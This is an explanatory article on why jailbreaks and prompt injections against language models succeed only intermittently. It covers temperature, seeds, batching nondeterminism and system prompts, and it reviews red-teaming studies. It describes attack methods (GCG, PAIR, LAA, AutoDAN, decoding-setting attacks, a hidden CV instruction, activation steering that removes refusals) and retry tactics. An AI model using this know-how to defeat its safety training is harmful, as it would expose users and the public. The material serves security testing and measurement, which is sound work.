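# Why the Same Prompt Breaks a Language Model Only Some of the Time, and What This Means for Security Testing

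## What does it mean for a prompt to work only some of the time?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, selects one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons, and to follow the instructions of whoever deploys them. Attackers get around this training in two main ways. A jailbreak is a prompt by which a user gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is text, often hidden in a document or web page, that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In both cases, the same words can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next, even if nothing else has changed.

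In *Non-Deterministic Nature of Prompt Injection*, published by the security company NCC Group in April 2024, Selvi (2024) entered text meant to override an application's hidden instructions and make it answer "Secure" to everything. It answered "Insecure". A tester used to conventional software might have stopped there and recorded the application as protected. Selvi repeated the same text and got "Secure". The demonstration doesn't report the number of attempts, so it shows that the outcome varies but not how often the attack works. The outcome varies because of how the model selects its tokens.

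### How a model selects the next token

The model starts from a single string of text, its context. In a chatbot, this string usually opens with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the application places before whatever the user types. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, whose system prompt is 1,700 words long. Earlier turns of the conversation, retrieved documents, tool outputs and stored memory may follow. The context state is everything in this string except the prompt under test.

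From the context the model computes a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With a temperature T, the probability of token i is

P(i) = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

where uᵢ is the score of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin work through the phrase "So long and thanks for" with a toy vocabulary of four words. The scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". At T = 1 the formula gives them probabilities of 44%, 33%, 15% and 8%.

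Chance enters during decoding, the step that chooses one token using these probabilities. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token, here "all", so in principle it returns the same string every time for the same context. Developers seldom use it with large models, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, because the text comes out generic and repetitive. The usual method is to draw a token at random in proportion to its probability. This is like laying the four probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and picking a random point. A point at 0.30 falls in the stretch for "all", and a point at 0.52 falls in the stretch for "the". The random seed is the number that starts the computer's random number generator, so reusing a seed repeats the series of points and changing it gives a new one.

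Temperature (T) controls how strongly the draw favors high-scoring words. The scores are divided by T, so a value below 1 widens the gaps between them and a value above 1 narrows them. In the toy example, the probability of "all" rises to 59% at T = 0.5 and 95% at T = 0.1, and falls to 27% at T = 10, where the four words are almost equally likely. As T approaches 0, the draw turns into greedy decoding, which is why engineers call greedy decoding "temperature 0".

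Commercial services do not promise that setting the temperature to 0 will eliminate the variation. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes responses at temperature 0 as "mostly deterministic", and offers only a "best effort" to repeat a response when the caller fixes the seed. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) also saw some models' output vary under greedy decoding.

Several recent models don't let developers change the temperature, so companies that build on them must accept whatever randomness the provider has chosen. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to remove the temperature setting unless the model's reasoning is switched off, which GPT-6 Astra does not allow. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to omit the setting. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, the temperature for that model on Amazon's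 cloud platform must be 1.0 or left unset.

### A choice between two options

Suppose that a model's whole response hung on one choice between two tokens, one that opens a refusal and one that opens a compliant answer. Let D be refusal's lead, that is, its score minus the score of compliance. The softmax formula then reduces to

p(comply) = 1 / (1 + exp(D / T))

With D = 4, the model always refuses under greedy decoding. Under sampling, it complies on about 0.03% of attempts (1 in 3,000) at T = 0.5, 1.8% (1 in 56) at T = 1, and 6.5% (1 in 15) at T = 1.5. When compliance is the more likely response, the model always complies under greedy decoding and sometimes refuses under sampling, as the right-hand column shows.

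| Temperature | p(comply), refusal ahead by 4 | p(comply), compliance ahead by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.03% | 88% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 73% |
| 1.5 | 6.5% | 66% |

A higher temperature moves both cases toward 50%, making a well-defended prompt riskier and a badly defended one somewhat safer. A tester who looked only at temperature 0 would misjudge both. The effect also appears in experiments. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that about a third of the harmful prompts in its main test drew different safety decisions as seed and temperature varied.

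Surrounding text, such as a new system prompt or an earlier turn, changes the scores and therefore D, but not T. If added text cuts refusal's lead from 4 to 2, the chance of compliance at T = 1 rises from 1.8% to 11.9%. Cutting the lead from 10 to 8 raises the chance from about 0.005% to 0.03%, an increase that a test of a few hundred attempts would probably miss. The effect of added text therefore depends on how close the prompt already was to the balance point.

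Many systems also apply a cut-off called top-p, which can make the chance of compliance jump after a modest change in settings. Google Cloud describes it as adding up token probabilities, starting with the most probable token, until they reach a set value, then discarding the remaining tokens. Suppose top-p is 0.95, D = 4, and the software applies the temperature before the cut-off. At T = 1, refusal has a probability of 98.2%, which exceeds the cut-off, so compliance is discarded and its chance is zero. At T = 1.5, refusal has only 93.5%, so compliance is kept and has a 6.5% chance.

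### From one token to a whole response

A real refusal is a sequence of tokens, and each token becomes part of the context for the next. The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything that precedes it. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a study of models that refuse too readily, measures the chance of a refusal on this basis. The method takes a list of stock refusals, multiplies out the token probabilities for each one, and adds up the results. The chance of a harmful response has the same form:

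p = Σ P(y | context), summed over every response y that breaks the safety rules

A harmful answer can be worded in too many ways to add up the probability of each one, so testers estimate the total by running the system many times and counting how often the answer is harmful.

The opening token does not fully determine whether a response is harmful. Suppose a model opens with a refusal on 98.2% of attempts and with compliance on 1.8%. In half of the responses that open with compliance, the model switches to a refusal a sentence later. In 1% of those that open with a refusal, it goes on to supply the forbidden content. The total chance of a harmful response is then 1.8% × 0.5 + 98.2% × 0.01, or about 1.9%, and slightly more than half of the harmful responses began as refusals.

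Refusals in real models do seem to depend heavily on the start of the response. *SafeThinker* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Qi and colleagues, describes safety training as shallow because it mainly shifts the probabilities of refusal tokens in the first few steps, after which the model's probabilities drift back toward what they were before that training. On this account, if an unlikely draw gets an attempt past those first steps, safety training does little to stop it afterwards.

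Reasoning models generate "thinking" text before they answer, and Claude Fable 5.2 always does so. Because this text is sampled, it can differ between two attempts at the same prompt. However, *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that the model's internal state at the first thinking token already strongly encodes whether it will refuse or comply, and closely matches the final response. This suggests that for many prompts the context largely determines the outcome before much sampling takes place. Chance would then matter most for prompts where refusal and compliance are almost equally likely.

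### The failure probability

A failure is an attempt on which the system does what its safety rules forbid, so an attack succeeds when the system fails. An attempt is one run on one input, giving one sampled response or one sampled conversation. The quantity of interest is the chance that an attempt ends in failure:

p(model, prompt, context state, decoding settings)

A change in any of the four can change p. With all four held constant and a new seed for each attempt, p is a fixed number, though a single attempt shows only one outcome. Fixing the seed as well may make the system repeat the same response, but attempts with other seeds can still produce different ones.

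Most published studies instead report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of tested requests on which a judge counts the attack as successful. The judge may be a person, a keyword rule or another model. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version in which each request scores 1 if the judge counts any response within the permitted number of attempts as successful, and 0 otherwise. The ASR is the average of these scores.

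The failure probability describes one prompt in one setting, whereas the attack success rate (ASR) combines results from many. Suppose a test makes one attempt on each of 100 requests and finds an ASR of 50%. Every request may have a failure probability of 50%, in which case repeated attempts would probably succeed on all of them. Or half of the requests may break the model every time and the other half never, in which case repeated attempts wouldn't help the attacker. Monteuuis and colleagues describe a published jailbreak method with a reported ASR of 80% whose prompts worked on only 5 of 10 consecutive attempts. They treat the ASR as a random variable because rerunning a test with different random seeds can change it.

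An ASR of zero can mislead in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2-7B, a small, older model from Meta, 50 harmful requests in their original wording, without any jailbreak. With one response per request, none of their three judging methods found a success. They then sampled 100 responses to each request at a temperature of 0.8, their software's default. This time, half of the requests produced at least one response that a judge model classified as harmful, and an informal manual review put the share at about 42%. They write that the result suggests "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion" of unsafe behaviour, but they offer this only as a hypothesis because some of the extra successes may be incoherent text that the judge misclassified. Even the lower figure suggests that one refusal isn't enough to show that a request is safe.

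### The contrast with ordinary software flaws

Security testers are used to flaws they can reproduce reliably. In an SQL injection, for example, an attacker types a fragment of database code into a website's search box, and the database executes it. If the input triggers the flaw once, it will do so every time under the same conditions, because the database is deterministic. One successful run therefore proves the flaw exists, and one run without effect normally rules out that input. Some conventional flaws are intermittent, notably those that depend on the exact timing of two processes, but testers regard them as awkward exceptions, whereas intermittent flaws are normal in a language model that samples its output.

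Prompt injection may also be harder to fix than a conventional software flaw such as SQL injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may follow that instruction. Developers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats a user's input as a command. A language model has no equivalent boundary, because it receives both instructions and data as text and uses all of it to predict the next token. Defences can lower the probability that the model follows the hidden line, but David C thinks it quite possible that none will ever eliminate the risk as parameterised queries do for SQL injection.

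An injection that fails once may succeed on a later attempt, so Selvi advises testers to send it, or slight variants of it, several times. Selvi also advises them to verify every apparent success, because a model may output "previous instructions" that never existed, which can look like a leak.

Vendors have also begun to include probabilities in their rules. OpenAI (2026) pays outside researchers to report safety problems, but it accepts a report of a prompt injection against its agents only if the behaviour is reproducible at least 50% of the time. This threshold spares OpenAI's staff from investigating flukes, but it also excludes an injection that works one time in five, which an attacker who can retry could still use.

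## How much do temperature and random seed change the answer to a fixed request?

In 2023 Huang and colleagues showed that an attacker could get harmful answers from open language models by changing only the decoding settings. For each request, they tried 49 combinations of settings and sampled eight responses under each. A scoring model picked the most harmful-looking of the 392 responses, and the attack counted as a success if a judge found that response harmful. On Llama 2 13B, a chat model from Meta, they reported a success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to the request. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues later re-examined the method in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026).

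GCG had fewer chances to succeed than the other attack because its test sampled only one response per request. A request with a failure probability of 1% has a 98% chance of failing at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore reran the experiment on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 with the same 100 requests. They sampled 49 responses to each request under every setting and added temperatures of 1.5 and 2. The average chance that a single response was harmful stayed near 20% under almost all settings, changing only at the highest temperatures. The spread between requests changed much more. As the temperature rose, the failure probability fell for many requests but rose from practically zero to slightly above zero for others.

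The formula for a choice between two tokens produces a similar pattern. Suppose refusal leads by 4 on 80 requests and compliance leads by 4 on another 20. One attempt at each request gives 20 failures under greedy decoding, about 21 at T = 1 and about 24 at T = 1.5. The average failure rate changes little, but the number of requests that can fail rises from 20 to 100. A higher temperature would therefore help an attacker very little with one attempt per request, but a great deal with hundreds.

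### How often the answer changes

*The Instability of Safety* (Erik Larsen, revised October 2026) measures how often a single request gets different answers, which an average over many requests does not show. It tested four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The 876 harmful prompts came from two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, and did not use jailbreaks. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, which gave 70,080 responses. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

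The flip rate is the share of prompts whose label changed at least once across the 20 runs. It ranged from 18.4% for Gemma 3 to 27.7% for Qwen 3. It was 27.3% for Llama 3.1, or 32% when a different judge model, Llama 3.1 70B, assigned the labels.

A flip rate treats one stray label in 20 the same as an even split. Larsen therefore also defines a Safety Stability Index for each prompt:

Safety Stability Index = (number of responses with the most common label) / (total number of responses)

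A prompt whose responses all get the same label has an index of 1, and one whose responses divide evenly among the three labels has an index of about a third. One request for copyrighted material drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones, so its index was 11/20, or 0.55. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its index is below 0.8, meaning fewer than 16 of the 20 responses agree. By this standard, 6.7% of prompts were unstable for Gemma 3 and 12.0% for Qwen 2.5, with the other two models in between. Many of the flips were therefore occasional departures from a clear majority.

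Larsen also computed the flip rate across the five seeds at each temperature, to separate the effect of the seed from that of temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

The rates in the table come from five runs per prompt, so they are not directly comparable with the 18% to 28% from 20 runs. More runs give a rare label more chances to appear. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing at least once in five runs and an 18% chance in 20.

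Temperature had a clear but small effect on stability. The mean Safety Stability Index within a temperature fell from 0.977 at T = 0 to 0.942 at T = 1. Larsen also reports a Kendall's W of 0.038. This statistic is 1 if the four temperatures have the same order of stability for every prompt and 0 if there is no agreement across prompts. Most prompts kept one label at every temperature, so the temperatures could not be ranked for them. The result is still highly statistically significant because the test covered about 3,500 pairs of prompt and model, enough to detect a very small effect.

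Much of the instability came from requests about copyright. Larsen sorted the prompts into types of harm by keyword and found that 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of the 118 hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests. Keyword sorting is rough, and 292 prompts matched no category, but the contrast suggests that these models are least consistent where their training leaves it unclear whether an answer would be harmful. A high flip rate on such a test set is therefore weak evidence that a model will sometimes explain how to build a weapon.

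The flip rate also depends on how partial compliance is counted. The average across the four models is 24.9% when partial compliance is its own label, 17.8% when it counts as compliance, and 11.4% when it counts as refusal, so that only a full answer is a failure. More than half of the prompts that flipped therefore did so only between refusal and partial compliance.

Prompts that drew more compliance tended to be less stable, with a rank correlation between −0.47 and −0.70 depending on the model. This would be expected if they lay closer to the balance point between refusal and compliance. But a higher temperature did not produce more compliance overall. The rate of full compliance was lowest, 3.0%, at T = 1. Larsen suggests that the output at this temperature was sometimes too incoherent to answer the request. If so, the low rate is poor evidence of safety.

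### Whether a higher temperature helps an attacker

Larsen's prompts contained no jailbreaks. Experiments with prompts designed to get past refusals have found large increases with temperature, small increases and decreases.

*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports the largest increase. The success rate of a jailbreak method called LAA against a model in its default state rose tenfold between T = 0 and T = 1. Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) found much smaller changes in *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*. They gave nine open models 989 prompts that sought help with financial misconduct, often under a professional pretext. Several of the models, including Olmo-3-32B-Think, generate reasoning before they answer. Three judge models read both the reasoning and the final answer, and a response counted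 as harmful if at least two judges agreed that it was. The table shows four of the nine models alongside LAA.

| Test | Source | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAA jailbreak, default state | *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* | 2% | – | 20% |
| Olmo-3-32B-Think, financial prompts | Dimino and colleagues | 91.7% | 92.2% | 94.2% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, financial prompts | Dimino and colleagues | 79.1% | 84.1% | 82.5% |
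| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, financial prompts | Dimino and colleagues | 53.3% | 53.6% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, financial prompts | Dimino and colleagues | 86.7% | 85.5% | 84.2% |

Dimino and colleagues conclude that more randomness makes jailbreaks more successful and the resulting disclosures more severe, but their evidence for a general increase in success is modest. Eight of the nine models had a higher success rate at T = 1 than at T = 0, though for five of them the difference was under 2 percentage points. With 989 prompts, chance alone could move a result at T = 1 by about a point in either direction. The ninth model, Qwen3-8B, had a lower success rate at T = 1. Dimino and colleagues suggest that random choices may disrupt a smaller model's answer so much that it no longer contains anything usable.

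Monteuuis and colleagues also found no consistent direction when they tested four automated jailbreak methods against open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. Changing the target model's temperature raised the success rate in some cases and lowered it in others, by up to 18 points. Rerunning the attacks with a new random seed moved most results by up to 20 points, so the effect of temperature was hard to tell apart from chance. The exception was the 70B model, where attacks that searched for prompts at a higher temperature did somewhat better. Because the ranking of the attacks never changed, Monteuuis and colleagues advise that researchers need not report the target's temperature at evaluation. This is reasonable for comparing attacks, but less so for estimating how often a particular system fails, where a difference of 18 points is important.

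Differences in the starting success rate explain part of the disagreement. A higher temperature pulls each prompt's failure probability toward 50%, so an attack that succeeds on 2% of requests can gain much more than one that succeeds on 87%. The fall in the success rate for Qwen3-8B fits this explanation. The rise for Olmo-3-32B-Think, which started even higher, fits only if the prompts it refused had failure probabilities closer to 50% than the ones it answered. The two-token formula also leaves out the loss of coherence at high temperatures, which turns some responses that would have been failures into useless text. A tester therefore can't assume that either the lowest or the highest temperature is the worst case for a given system.

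### Why answers vary at temperature 0

Larsen found that outputs varied between seeds even under greedy decoding, where the seed should make no difference. Llama 3.1 gave exactly the same text with all five seeds on only 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 on only 17.6%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw the same problem when they allowed only the most probable token. In one pair of runs, the text matched until the model wrote "people's behavior" in one and "people's thoughts and behaviors" in the other.

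This happens because a computer stores each number with limited precision and rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose it keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Real systems keep more digits, but a model computes its token scores from very long sums, and small differences remain.

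The order changes because servers process several users' requests together in a batch to save time. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that kernels, the programs that carry out each operation on the graphics processor, split long sums into blocks in a way that depends on the batch size. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different scores depending on how many other requests arrive at the same time.

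*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, identifies changes in batch size as the main reason identical requests get different answers. Each kernel gives the same result every time for the same batch, but the batch size varies with the load on the server. Many engineers had blamed the processor's parallel cores, which may finish in a different order on each run. The post, which Willison (2025) quotes, rejects this explanation because a model's calculations usually contain no step whose result depends on which core finishes first. A page of the same title by Morph (2026), a company that sells code-editing models, reports that 1,000 identical runs gave 80 different outputs.

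The effect of batching is irregular. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen3-8B ran one prompt under greedy decoding, first alone and then in four kinds of batch. In a batch of eight identical copies, the output first differed from that of the solo run at the 58th token. In batches of 32 and 128 copies, and in a mixed batch of 128, the output did not change. Because the test used one prompt, it shows that batching can change the answer but not how often it does.

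A tiny difference in scores matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and" something else. The model scores "eggs" at 0.500 and "butter" at 0.499, and a different order of addition reverses their ranking. Greedy decoding then chooses the other word, and everything after it may change. Because the tie can be between two equally harmless words, the wording changes much more often than the decision to refuse or comply. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 varied its text on more than 80% of Larsen's prompts, but the label changed on only 9.2%.

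### How often batching changes a refusal

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, measured this effect on safety decisions. The main experiment ran three small models (1 to 3 billion parameters) at temperature 0 and compared their answers to the same prompts under different batch conditions. The automatically assigned label changed in 0.51% of the safety results and 0.14% of the results on ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions. Kadadekar then read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be real. Most of the others were reworded refusals that the scoring software had misread. The corrected rate was about 0.16%.

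Larsen's flip rates at temperature 0, between 4.9% and 12.0%, are far higher than Kadadekar's, partly because the two studies count differently. Larsen counts a prompt as flipped if any of five responses gets a different label, even if the change is only from refusal to partial compliance. Some flips occurred only because the judge gave different labels to identical texts, including at least 9 of the 81 flips for Qwen 2.5. Kadadekar's corrected figure excludes such errors, but it relies on one reviewer's judgement. The studies also used different models and prompts. For clear-cut changes between refusal and compliance, Kadadekar's lower figure is probably the better guide, at least for small models.

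Kadadekar also tested 15 models with automatic scoring and found rates from zero to 2.39%. The type of safety training had no detectable connection with the rate. The best predictor was how often batching changed the model's text at all, with a correlation of 0.91. Changes toward refusal outnumbered changes toward compliance by 159 to 81, so batching did not make these models less safe overall. But a prompt near the balance point may still pass when a tester sends it alone and fail on a busy server, even at temperature 0.

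### Making the output repeatable

Thinking Machines also published a fix, which rewrites the kernels for normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention so that each adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B then gave identical output in 1,000 runs, but the first version of the kernels reduced the amount of text the server could produce by about 61.5%. The developers of SGLang, a widely used serving program, later cut the loss to about 34%.

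Kadadekar used a similar mode in another serving program, vLLM, to check whether batching caused the changed refusals. Kadadekar reran 55 cases in which the label had changed before, on the same hardware. The label changed again in 22 of them in the standard mode but in none in the batch-invariant mode, where the output was word-for-word identical.

Few live services have adopted such modes. *LLM-42* (2026) points out that one request that needs repeatable output can force the whole batch through the slower kernels, which in its test cut the server's output by 56%. Its explanation is that operators therefore keep these modes for debugging and verification. Later work has reduced the cost:

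- *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a controlled shape instead of replacing the kernels. It reports 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant methods on three large models.
- *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the shape of the batch, which adds 5.4% to 6.9% to the response time. The batch-invariant mode of vLLM more than doubles it.
- *Detent* (2026) keeps the batch-invariant kernels but prevents the make-up of the batch from affecting which kernel the server selects.
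- *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, describes batch-invariant kernels built in from the start with "minimal performance overhead".

Computing overhead is thus becoming a weaker reason to accept unrepeatable output. Joshi and colleagues object to making output repeatable at all. They argue that a model defines a range of possible answers, and that a test which sees only one answer per prompt will miss rare but dangerous ones. They add that an attacker who finds a working exploit against a fully deterministic system can use it every time. Both points are sound criticisms of greedy decoding, but they apply less to batch-invariant kernels, which fix the token scores and leave the draw random. A server can use such kernels and still sample at T = 1 with a new seed for each attempt. A borderline prompt then still has a failure probability well above zero, and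 a tester who records the seed can replay any failure exactly.

### Frontier models and fixed temperatures

There is little evidence on the strongest commercial models, partly because their providers' terms of service restrict jailbreak testing. For this reason, Monteuuis and colleagues used only harmless prompts when they tested two of Anthropic's models at temperature 0. Their 20 prompts covered facts, arithmetic, code, creative writing and reasoning, and they sent each one ten times. The responses matched exactly in 98.5% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test measured wording, not refusals, so it doesn't give a failure probability, but it shows that two models from one provider can differ greatly in how repeatable their responses are.

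OpenAI introduced a seed setting and a code that identifies the system's current configuration, but according to Joshi and colleagues, the company promised only "mostly consistent" output. Providers can also change their hardware or software, or put a new version of a model under the same name. If a result fails to repeat a month later, the cause may therefore be a change in the system rather than random sampling.

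Testers can't compare temperatures on models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, whose providers tell developers to leave the temperature unset. The small open models are only a loose guide. In Larsen's experiment, three of the four were least stable at T = 1, the only value that Amazon's platform accepts for Claude Fable 5, but Larsen warns that larger models may behave differently. Testers therefore have to estimate the failure probability of such a service from repeated attempts on the service itself, at the setting that its users and attackers get.

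## How do the system prompt and other surrounding text change the odds?

Most benchmarks test a model with little in its context besides the prompt. Applications usually add other text, which can change how much more likely the model is to refuse than comply, even when the attack stays the same.

### Ordinary system prompts

*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park et al., August 2026) isolates the effect of the system prompt. It covers seven open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and 50 harmful requests from AdvBench. Three automated methods turned each request into a jailbreak. In PAIR, a second model repeatedly rewrites the request. LAA uses the target model's token probabilities to search for a string to add, and AutoDAN evolves hand-written jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm.

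Park and colleagues built the attack prompts against each model in its default state, then reused them unchanged under five system prompts, each describing one of the "Big Five" personality traits from psychology. The prompt for openness describes a person with a vivid imagination and a passion for the arts. All runs used temperature 0, and GPT-4 judged the responses. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for five of the 21 pairs of model and attack.

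| Model and attack | Default | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, LAA | 2% | 14% | 58% | 16% | 10% | 44% |
| Llama 2 13B, LAA | 14% | 38% | 14% | 18% | 6% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B, LAA | 88% | 84% | 76% | 80% | 72% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LAA | 90% | 82% | 86% | 38% | 52% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AutoDAN | 54% | 58% | 42% | 36% | 2% | 48% |

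At least one personality prompt raised the ASR above its default value in 18 of the 21 pairs, but the effect was not uniform. In nine of those pairs, the largest rise was one or two requests out of 50, and some rise that small is likely when five prompts are tried. At least one prompt also lowered the ASR in 12 pairs. The ASR changed by more than 20 points in only four pairs, all with Llama models.

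The jump from 2% to 58% also depended on the requests. When Park and colleagues ran all 520 AdvBench requests, the conscientiousness prompt still raised the ASR from 1.5% to 53.9%. On two other sets of harmful requests, MaliciousInstruct and JailbreakBench, the same attack on the same model never succeeded in any of the six states. Those two tests used a keyword rule as the judge, but the ASR on AdvBench also rose under that rule, from 2% to 56%, so the change of judge doesn't explain the difference.

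The effect of each personality prompt depended on the model and the attack. The conscientiousness prompt that made Llama 2 7B so vulnerable to LAA left AutoDAN's success rate on that model at 16%. The agreeableness prompt almost eliminated AutoDAN's success on Llama 3.1 8B but raised it from 8% to 18% on Mistral 7B. A developer therefore can't make a model safer by picking a personality that did well in someone else's test.

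Everyday job descriptions had similar effects. Park and colleagues drew 15 role prompts from a public collection and ran LAA against the two Llama 2 models. On the 13B model, where the default ASR was 14%, "Performance Engineer" lowered it by 10 points and "Philosophy Tutor" raised it by 50, with the other prompts falling between these extremes. On the 7B model, where the default was 2%, all 15 prompts raised the ASR, to between 10% and 86%. "Data Analyst" gave an ASR of 74% on the 7B model but 12% on the 13B model.

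An attacker doesn't need to know the system prompt to benefit from it. When Park and colleagues rebuilt the LAA prompts with the personality already in place, success rates changed by at most 12 points and did not generally improve. About 80% of the added strings they compared were identical to those built against the default state.

Park and colleagues also tested whether the effect came from the personality or from the exact words. They used GPT-4o to write ten paraphrases of each personality prompt and tested them on Llama 2 13B under LAA. The five traits ranked in the same order by average ASR as they had with the original prompts, from openness at 46.8% to agreeableness at 18.4%, and the trait accounted for about 74% of the variance. The prompt's meaning therefore mattered, but so did its wording. The original agreeableness prompt had looked protective because it lowered the ASR from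 14% to 6%. Its paraphrases gave ASRs between 8% and 32%, and only one of the ten was below the default.

These results come from small models dating from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence of how far a system prompt would move a current frontier model. The system prompts changed only how well a jailbreak worked. Without one, the models did not answer the harmful requests in any state.

### A score for stability across states

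Park and colleagues propose a State Sensitivity Indicator to report alongside the ASR:

State Sensitivity Indicator = 1 − 2 × (standard deviation of the ASR across the tested states)

The ASR is a number from 0 to 1, so its standard deviation can't exceed 0.5, and the indicator also runs from 0 to 1. Despite the name, a higher value means the model is less sensitive. Larsen's Safety Stability Index instead compares repeated responses to a single prompt.

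Testing only in the default state would make Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B look almost equally vulnerable to LAA, with ASRs of 88% and 90%. Across all six states, Llama 3 8B has a mean ASR of 78.7% and a standard deviation of 6.0 points, while Llama 3.1 8B has a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 18.9 points. The indicator is 1 minus twice the standard deviation, expressed as a fraction, so it is about 0.881 for Llama 3 8B and 0.621 for Llama 3.1 8B.

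The indicator does not measure whether the variation is dangerous. Llama 3.1 8B scores badly because every personality prompt made it safer than its default, so the default test had already found the worst of the six cases. Vicuna 7B scores 0.977 under the same attack because it fails on at least 94% of requests whatever the system prompt. Small but serious changes can also leave the score high. PAIR never succeeded against Llama 2 13B in the default state but succeeded 14% of the time under the extraversion prompt, yet the indicator for that pair is 0.893. The highest ASR in any tested state would be more useful to a security team.

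### Context and temperature together

The effect of a system prompt also depends on the temperature. Park and colleagues repeated the three attacks on Llama 2 7B at several temperatures. For LAA, the differences between states were largest at T = 0 and shrank as the temperature rose, partly because the default ASR rose from 2% to 20% at T = 1. For AutoDAN, the states gave nearly identical results at T = 0 but differed more at higher temperatures. PAIR showed no clear trend.

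The formula for a choice between two tokens can produce both patterns. Suppose refusal leads by 1.4 in the default state, and a system prompt puts compliance ahead by 0.4. The failure probabilities are 0% and 100% under greedy decoding, but about 20% and 60% when sampling at T = 1. Now suppose refusal leads by 4 in one state and by 1 in another. The failure probabilities are 0% in both states under greedy decoding, but 1.8% and 27% at T = 1. A test at temperature 0 can therefore exaggerate the effect of a system prompt or miss it.

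### The refusal signal inside the model

A language model computes its token scores in a series of layers. At each layer it holds a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, for every token. Park and colleagues looked for a link between Llama 2 13B's hidden states and the outcome of attacks with LAA. They recorded the hidden state at the last input token, before the model had generated anything, for 50 requests in each of the six states. They then trained a linear probe, a formula that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, to separate successful attacks from failed ones.

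The probe's AUROC was between 0.971 and 0.976, depending on the layer. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect probe would give 1. Each state's average score also correlated with its ASR, at 0.94. The probe could therefore largely predict the outcome before the first token of the response, as one would expect if the context had already set how far refusal was ahead of compliance.

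When Park and colleagues trained the probe on the personality prompts and tested it on the 15 role prompts, the AUROC fell to 0.890 and the correlation to 0.61. Part of what the probe had learned was probably specific to the style of the personality prompts. Park and colleagues don't claim that the signal causes refusal, since a probe can pick up something that only accompanies the real cause.

Showing causation requires changing the hidden states and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They defined a "compliant persona" direction as the average difference between hidden states under instructions to be compliant and under instructions to be the opposite. Adding this direction to Llama's hidden states cut its refusal rate on 313 harmful prompts from 97.4% to 1.6%. Then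 removing it at layer 20 brought the rate back to 96.8%, while removing a random direction at a nearby layer had no effect. The pattern in Qwen was the same but weaker.

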